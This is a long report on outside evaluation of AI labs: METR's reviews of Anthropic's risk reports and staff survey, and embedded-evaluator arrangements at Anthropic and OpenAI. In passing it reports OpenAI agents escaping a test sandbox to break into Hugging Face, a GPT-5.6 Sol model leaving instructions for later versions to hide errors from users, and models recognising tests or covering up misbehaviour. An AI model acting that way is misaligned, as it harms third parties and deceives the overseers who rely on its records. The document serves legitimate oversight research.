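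METR tried to verify Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account did not substantially contradict the company's answers, but a single interview is weak evidence because most employees would know only part of how a model was trained. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model.

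An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that its behaviour tests weren't distorted by models noticing they were being tested.

Some of METR's advice concerned data that Anthropic had not yet collected. A company that says it has found no worrying incidents has to show that it looked for them, so METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and share them with reviewers. The incidents in Rep. Casar's letter began about six months after the review, and Anthropic did not catch them promptly, whatever it had done in response to this advice.

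Anthropic kept changing its reports during later reviews. METR (2026) assessed two versions of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected the public version to eventually resemble the second.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review covered a different risk, that AI might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had argued in its February report that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6, based mainly on the survey of 16 employees mentioned earlier. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the questionnaire in detail.

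The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely", so such a result can't support a claim that the risk is very low.

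METR also thinks the survey's wording could have led employees to give answers that made the model look weaker, although it considers it reasonable to tell people what a survey is for. The title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards, and employees read in the opening line that the company would use the results to rule that level in or out. The heading above the key question mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

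Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged these five to clarify what they meant, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's original review found the report wrong, because one of the five had never directly answered the question and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The other four had changed their minds or said they had been thinking of a different threshold.

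METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the alarming answers creates a bias even without pressure. Anthropic would not have contacted an employee who misread the question and ticked "unlikely", so corrections could only make the result more reassuring.

METR had two further doubts about the survey. In its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity, it had found that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. It also thought the survey asked about the wrong event. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast without AI having fully replaced anyone.

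METR eventually agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the report. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's later agreement does not show that the company had enough evidence at the time.

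### What a better survey would ask, and of whom

METR recommends letting employees give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)". It also recommends neutral wording, more participants, and reporting what access each participant had to the model and for how long. Access matters because people who have hardly used a model can't know what it would do for someone who had spent weeks with it.

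Five of 16 is 31%, but if the 16 were a random sample of a much larger research staff, the share of that staff who would have given such an answer at first could plausibly be between 11% and 59%. With 50 of 160, the range would shrink to roughly 24% to 39%. A larger sample would not fix the answer options, though. With the same lowest box, a survey of 1,000 people would only measure more precisely how many thought the chance was below 50%.

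Even a larger sample may overrepresent the model's most enthusiastic users if staff volunteer for it. It would be better to draw names at random from everyone who has used the model for research for some minimum time. The report could then show results for light and heavy users separately. If heavy users gave higher estimates, that difference would be the most useful part of the result, and an average would hide it.

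The follow-up questions need the same care. The company could contact every participant, or a random selection, and let an outsider hold the conversations, as METR tried to do during the 2025 pilot. It could also include questions with checkable answers. For example, employees could predict which of ten real research tasks the model will complete unaided, and the company could then have the model try them. If the predictions are badly wrong, the same employees' estimates of whether the model could replace a colleague deserve less trust. In the 2025 review, METR had already urged Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance.

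Staff opinion can also mislead in the other direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence too. The employees had answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company as much. A programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a colleague's decision or for an experiment to finish.

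### When the estimate sits on the threshold

By August 2026, Anthropic was quantifying how much AI sped up its research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company's policy specifies the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its changes. A threshold based on speed avoids the gap that METR had criticised in May, though METR may not have been the reason for the change.

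Anthropic said in the report that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report and seen other internal data as part of a study of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic.

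The two versions of the report differed in tone. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

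Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether a model counts as having crossed the threshold depends on how the company handles uncertainty. If Anthropic had been as cautious here as it was about Mythos 5.1 and CB-1, it would have acted as though the July models had crossed the threshold. Reviewers could ask a developer to write down a rule for uncertain estimates before it has an estimate to defend.

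In response to the review, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

How much a reviewer can find depends on what it can read. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer with only the report can find a weak argument but can't check a claim against the records behind it.

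### One set of questions for four companies

In each of those reviews, METR responded to work that a developer had designed. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR designed the assessment itself, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied the data. METR chose to assess the risk from AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) that developers use inside their own companies.

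Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chain of thought. The company also answered questions about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR tested the models, wrote a private report for each company, and asked each company which of its confidential facts the public could see. METR then wrote the public report.

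This arrangement prevented companies from choosing a question that suited them, which Anthropic had been free to do in its survey. The assessment also covered a company from February 16 to March 16, instead of one model before its launch. A company about to release a product has reason to hurry its reviewers, and METR intends this kind of assessment to recur whether or not a release is planned.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. But they could remove or anonymise their own confidential information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also leave without public notice before it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part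 and then withdrew.

METR deliberately avoided drawing attention to differences between the four companies, partly to protect its working relationships, although asking them all the same questions should make comparison possible. It considers the pilot a step forward and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public. Without such standards, even an outsider who writes good questions depends on the company to decide which records answer them. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

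### Whether review comes too late

A common objection is that outside review comes after the developer has made its important choices, so it can improve the write-up but not the test. The staff survey supports this objection. Anthropic started sharing material for METR's review on March 6, 2026, after it had collected the answers, and METR published the review on May 8. METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections: saying that an employee had not directly answered, and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Neither correction made the answers more informative. Anthropic could have repeated the survey, but by then it had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover.

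The gpt-oss review is the clearest counterexample. OpenAI asked for advice after a trial run on another model and before the experiments it would rely on, and the advice changed both the training data and what the company measured. The 14-day limit kept the changes small, but a reviewer given the same 14 days after the release could not have affected the decision to release the model, because OpenAI could not have recalled the weights if a better test had given a worse result.

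The 2025 pilot is a less obvious case. Opus 4 was already in use, so METR's questions came too late to affect how Anthropic had trained or tested it. But they brought out a fact about its training that changed how much the existing evidence could support. METR also advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure on the chain of thought, and the company suggested steps toward this for future models. Developers repeat many of their tests with each new model, so advice that comes too late for one model can still help with the next, but only if the company remembers it and the next model doesn't need a different test.

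The objection holds for particular tests, but it doesn't justify rejecting outside review in general. Advice can change only the parts of a design that the developer has left open when it asks. Draft questions, training data and scoring rules are easy to change before the first run. Afterwards, a developer can often rerun an automated test, but it can't easily get fresh answers from employees who already know which answers worried their employer.

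Developers decide when to consult outside experts. One developer scored 0% in the December 2025 study of safety frameworks for promising to involve outsiders only "where appropriate". The same promise would have allowed OpenAI to seek advice on gpt-oss before the experiments, after them or never. A stronger commitment would give reviewers the test plan and the pass mark before the first run, with enough time to change either. OpenAI showed METR the plan for gpt-oss-120b in time, but not the pass mark.

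## Outside evaluators working inside the company

METR advised on the gpt-oss tests using documents that OpenAI sent, so OpenAI could withhold its pass mark by leaving it out. An evaluator embedded in the company can look for such information. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI laboratories embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. By late November both companies had made agreements with outside organisations, but the terms differ widely.

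### What an evaluator can influence from inside

An evaluator who is present when staff plan a training run may be able to influence which records the company keeps. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The company can keep the full record of every attempt, called a rollout, along with the scores and copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. It can also discard some of this to save storage, and an evaluator who arrives after the run has only what the company kept.

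The tools that make these records also need checking. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and wants companies to treat the tools that record what models do as critical to security. Outside evaluators can judge whether those tools work more easily by trying them on the company's own systems than by reading a description.

Access during training also lets outsiders test a model at stages they would otherwise never see. Until recently, companies called in outside evaluators only shortly before release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model conceals that it is working against its developer. A model may behave well in a final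 test only because it has learned to recognise tests. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine checkpoints, rollouts, training tasks and scores, as well as how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

TecnoAndroid reports an example from John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone with the training data and logs can establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. If the developer did, the score is poor evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

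An embedded evaluator may also influence which questions the company asks its staff. METR criticised the wording of Anthropic's staff survey after 16 people had answered it. An evaluator inside the company could have read the draft before it was sent out. They could also talk to employees who would not have answered METR's open call for volunteers in 2025.

According to TecnoAndroid, many researchers in the field, including Apollo's own, believe that permanent outside observers could have prevented an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, a group of the company's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their claim is hard to assess. OpenAI's own staff were present and didn't prevent the attack, so outsiders would have helped only if they had examined how the company contained that test or watched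 the logs while it ran.

An embedded evaluator can ask the company to keep a record or change a test, but under the terms reported in the press, neither company promises to do so. On the scale of influence described earlier, the evaluator may decide how to run its own assessment but is only consulted on the company's tests.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements for outside evaluators on October 15, 2026. According to Reuters, the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge publicly. Evaluators in the third tier have access like an employee's and publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

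SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that helped build Anthropic's virology exercises, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. SecureBio needs permission to publish its views on that chapter, but Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after the review.

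Reuters names no organisation in the second tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, on an arrangement covering model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended, and it was in talks with Hugging Face. Reuters doesn't place either company in a tier, but reports that all the partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage and come with more limited rights.

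METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could help METR learn about problems it would not have known to ask about.

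Accounts differ on what METR's six staff cannot see. Reuters says that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. A shorter Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as things Anthropic can redact before publication, and UA.News describes them similarly. If the second version is right, METR might be able to base a conclusion on a fact about the architecture that it could not publish.

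Evaluators' access matters most for customer data. If METR's staff can't read customers' conversations, they can examine how the company searches for misuse but can't check the results against the conversations.

METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. But the press reports don't establish who sets METR's priorities from week to week, or who defines the "narrow" investigations in the first tier. For SecureBio, choosing the scope may matter as much as having access. If it is allowed to review only a finished chapter, for instance, it can't examine a test that Anthropic considered and dropped.

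The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms cover part of this proposal, since METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted much more control over what evaluators published.

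### OpenAI's three-week pilot

OpenAI had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. Reuters had reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

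The two researchers found flaws in the monitoring and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact this summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose on their own whether it had done so. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood meant the pilot to show what deep access could look like, not to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. They expect future evaluations to be more open.

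A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in 2026, spending three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems. Developers were therefore letting outsiders work on internal systems before either chief executive promised employee-level access, but these visits were short, and each concerned a system the company was already using.

OpenAI agreed to different terms for another investigation that summer. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked on its premises for six days to study the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Readers of the monitoring summary have no such assurance. Because OpenAI negotiates terms for each investigation, evaluators who have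 the right to disclose redactions in one may not have it in the next.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. It calls their staff embedded assessors. The company linked the work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed and which provides for independent assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says assessors will receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

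**Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
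- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, behaviour that its monitoring flagged, and records of how staff intervened in training. Apollo can also query intermediate versions of a model and read the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning alongside the scores it received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

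OpenAI has already published some evidence about the first claim. It found that during training, its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo could use the rollouts and scores to investigate whether training had rewarded this. But the agreement covers only selected models, which may not include GPT-5.6 Sol.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. OpenAI's records may contain no attempt at subversion because none occurred, or because the monitoring missed it. METR and Redwood found flaws in that monitoring in the summer, so an empty record from before August is weak evidence that none occurred. Apollo would have to show that the company's systems could have caught an attempt before it could conclude much from an empty record.

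OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team stopped using a training task because the model kept cheating at it. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently, such as from the training logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

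A reasonable case for such a rule is that one engineer may be mistaken or have incomplete information. But asking for an attestation also tells the company what someone said, and a small team may be able to guess who said it. Apollo could look for independent proof instead, but this is harder when OpenAI has limited the models, dates and questions that Apollo may look into. Allowing Apollo to publish a statement that several employees had made separately would guard against mistakes without involving the company.

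METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run, and within those limits it decides what to search for and which experiments to run. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that a second assessment would examine whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour, but the two organisations were still discussing its scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the first assessment covers less than METR's own proposal for a broad survey.

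**Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Transluce will see those evaluations, their results, and selected models and safety documents. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also intend to do a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions.

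**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help monitor training runs, find the causes of bad behaviour and improve alignment. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. But it could change OpenAI's practices sooner than the other assessments, because the findings go directly to people who can act on them. If Goodfire helps redesign part of the training, someone else should judge whether the redesign worked.

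### Who controls what in each arrangement

The table uses "not reported" where the public accounts give no answer.

| Arrangement | Who sets the question | Access | Outside staff | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow scope; who sets it is not reported | Less than in the higher tiers | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic must approve |
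| Anthropic, second tier (no member named) | Not reported | More than in the first tier | Not reported | Not reported | No approval; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Broad remit; who sets priorities is not reported | Close to that of internal risk assessment teams | Six | Not reported | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI pilot (METR and Redwood) | Monitoring system; who chose it is not reported | Code, documents and some technical staff | Two | Three weeks | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact without disclosure |
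| OpenAI and Apollo | Four agreed claims | Relevant code, data, checkpoints and authorised staff | Six | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can limit the evidence shown |
| OpenAI and METR | METR, within one training run | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records | Not reported | Not reported | After OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Agreed scope: OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, tests, results and researchers | Not reported | Six weeks | Nothing on internal-only models |
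| OpenAI and Goodfire | Agreed aim: monitoring and improving training | Internal models and systems | Not reported | Not reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

Under OpenAI's November agreements, METR has the most freedom over its methods, but only within a single run. If the company stopped a smaller run because the model had behaved badly, METR would have no right under its agreement to examine that run. Apollo can examine several stages of development but is limited to the four claims.

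Most of these evaluators assess a model or a system. Transluce assesses the tests themselves, so its work most resembles the methodology review of gpt-oss. It could find that a test is unreliable or that OpenAI has no test for some kind of behaviour. The follow-on could also address how a result leads to a decision, which METR could not check in the gpt-oss review.

### Whether OpenAI's terms amount to employee-level access

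In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". After the November announcement, critics said OpenAI had offered much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), carried by Boise State Public Radio. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

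OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx values talking to employees because they "help you find your blind spots". If outsiders have to name a subject before asking about it, they won't learn about problems that nobody outside the company has heard of.

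Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral observer. But the article also cites METR's standard, published in October, under which outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

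Some criticism comes from people who worked on these arrangements. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed to it. All three left in a dispute with OpenAI, but they knew the negotiations first-hand. Whatever the reasons for the firings, thezvi expects them to make other employees more reluctant to talk to outsiders.

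OpenAI denies that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, choosing those that matter most for checking safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The spokesperson also said assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally.

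The point about standards is only partly convincing, because METR had published proposals in October and Anthropic had already given METR broader access. OpenAI therefore had examples to follow, even if the industry had no settled rules. Apollo accepts that a fully independent assessment needs the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. It calls its pilot an ambitious first step and considers it essential that OpenAI lets it explain its working conditions publicly.

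These limits matter more for some questions than for others. To find out whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs rollouts, scores and checkpoints more than it needs Slack, and it will have at least some of them. Staff messages matter much more for finding out whether employees noticed a warning sign and whether their managers acted on it. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI has given good access for some narrow technical questions but, on the evidence so far, not the employee-like access that Altman promised.

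### Whether six people can cover a laboratory

Anthropic compares METR's role with banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who rotate and draw on decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, adding that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports while also designing their own evaluations.

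Bank examiners also have legal authority to demand records, while METR's access depends on an agreement that Anthropic entered voluntarily. The comparison describes METR's day-to-day presence better than its powers.

Other security specialists were more favourable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Krell also thinks it is better than nothing, but wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to him directly, but its other partnerships would bring in more people, with narrower access.

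A team's size limits how rare a behaviour it is likely to find. Suppose, for example, that a training run produces a million rollouts and the model misbehaves in 100 of them, or one in 10,000. Six people who each read 50 rollouts a day would read 3,000 in ten working days. If they chose the rollouts at random, they would have about a 26% chance of seeing any of the 100. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 30,000, which would take 100 working days, longer than Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. Behaviour that occurs in one in 100 rollouts would almost certainly turn up on the first day.

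Instead of reading at random, evaluators can search for suspicious words or begin with cases that the company's monitors flagged, but then they may miss whatever the monitors miss. They can also have AI models do the reading. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on this in the Hugging Face investigation, because the three of them had far more material than they could read, and OpenAI had at first given them only two days on site. The investigators acknowledged that AI agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones reports that one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

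Krell is right that six people can't inspect everything, but METR can be useful without doing so. A small team with a full view of how a laboratory works can choose which records to inspect, and a company that can't predict the choice has a reason to keep all its records in order. This deterrent works only if the team is free to choose. METR seems to have that freedom at Anthropic, at least outside the closed categories. OpenAI has agreed on the subjects in advance, so its staff know which records the assessors won't ask to see.

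### What has changed as a result

Neither company appears to have documented a case in which an embedded evaluator's request led it to redesign a test or start keeping a new type of record.

The summer pilot at OpenAI comes closest. The company told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, and says the findings helped it strengthen them. Monitoring is one way developers gather safety data, so the fixes may well have improved OpenAI's records, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the visit from changes the company had already planned.

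More is public about the gpt-oss review, although METR was not embedded at OpenAI for that work. OpenAI published a record of its decisions, so an outsider can trace advice to a change in the training data. Nobody has published such a record for an embedded evaluator. A company could do so without revealing much about how its models work, for example by reporting that "we now keep checkpoints for longer."

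These arrangements are also new. Anthropic announced METR's access in mid-October, and OpenAI's November agreements were less than two weeks old when thezvi reviewed them. Transluce's assessment will probably be the first clear test, because it lasts only six weeks and covers evaluations that OpenAI already runs. If Transluce finds a gap in their coverage, OpenAI will have to decide whether to add an evaluation, and Transluce could check whether it did during the follow-on in 2027.

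## Citizen representatives in the design of safety tests

METR and Apollo can tell a developer how often its model misbehaves, but their expertise doesn't determine how much misbehaviour the public should have to accept. At present, developers' executives mostly decide that. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman as saying that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. Citizen representatives could give the public a say in it, but in the largest exercises so far, companies have asked lay people how an AI system should behave and designed the tests themselves.

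### What people inside the laboratories report

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies, interviewed 12 people for *Going public* between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to very large firms, and three were outside specialists in participation. Most could list methods such as citizens' juries and co-design workshops, but few could describe using them. They most often mentioned consultation, generally with experts, about a product's design or ease of use. The institute concluded that participation in these companies was piecemeal and gave participants no power to make decisions.

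The interviewees named several obstacles. Participation takes time and money, its benefits are hard to quantify, and few AI staff have a background in social science or experience with community groups. One interviewee wanted to do more of it but prioritized making language models truthful. Nobody in particular is responsible for this work, so the employees who do it often get no credit and may not know that colleagues have tried the same thing. Companies also have little reason to publish what they learn, and one interviewee thought publishing the methods could give away intellectual property.

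Some interviewees worried about "participation washing", in which a company consults people to look responsible. An employee of a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. If a company repeats a consultation until it likes the result, that result is not reliable evidence of what the public wants.

Another obstacle, especially for safety tests, is that people find it hard to comment on a system that has no particular use. One interviewee said a public discussion about the benefits and harms of AI models in general lacked focus and was not useful to the company. Product teams got clearer answers because they could show people something specific.

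The sample was small and far from random. The institute sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in participation. If even they knew of few projects, the rest of the industry was probably doing less. The longer version of *Going public* adds that Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022 and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team the following March. Such teams would be the most likely to run this kind of work. But the interviews ended within about two months of ChatGPT's release, and several companies have since consulted the public on a much larger scale.

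### Writing principles for a model

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, ran the best-documented exercise of this kind. It used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic already had a constitution, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how members of the public produced another.

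A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. On Polis, an online platform, participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

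To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns and found two. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other scores only 0.38, even if the first group is much larger. The lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution scored about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' levels of support softens this, because the larger group can't simply outvote the smaller one. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own voting group doesn't get this protection.

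The researchers made other choices that affected the outcome, and participants had no way to contest them. They accepted statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 separate ideas, so that the result would be comparable to Anthropic's constitution, which contained 95. They also rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that a model can't do this. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an agent today that can send emails could do it.

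About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, and they did equally well in language and mathematics. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard bias test, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were.

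Participants did not choose any of these tests. Huang and colleagues used five existing evaluations and acknowledge that none directly measures whether a model follows its constitution. The public had asked for answers that are easy to understand and for a model that adapts to people with disabilities. The bias test covers stereotypes about disabled people, but it can't show whether disabled people find the model easier to use. If participants had helped choose the tests, they could have asked for one that does.

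### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before it published the exercise described in its *Collective alignment* (2025). For that exercise, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants did not read the Spec.

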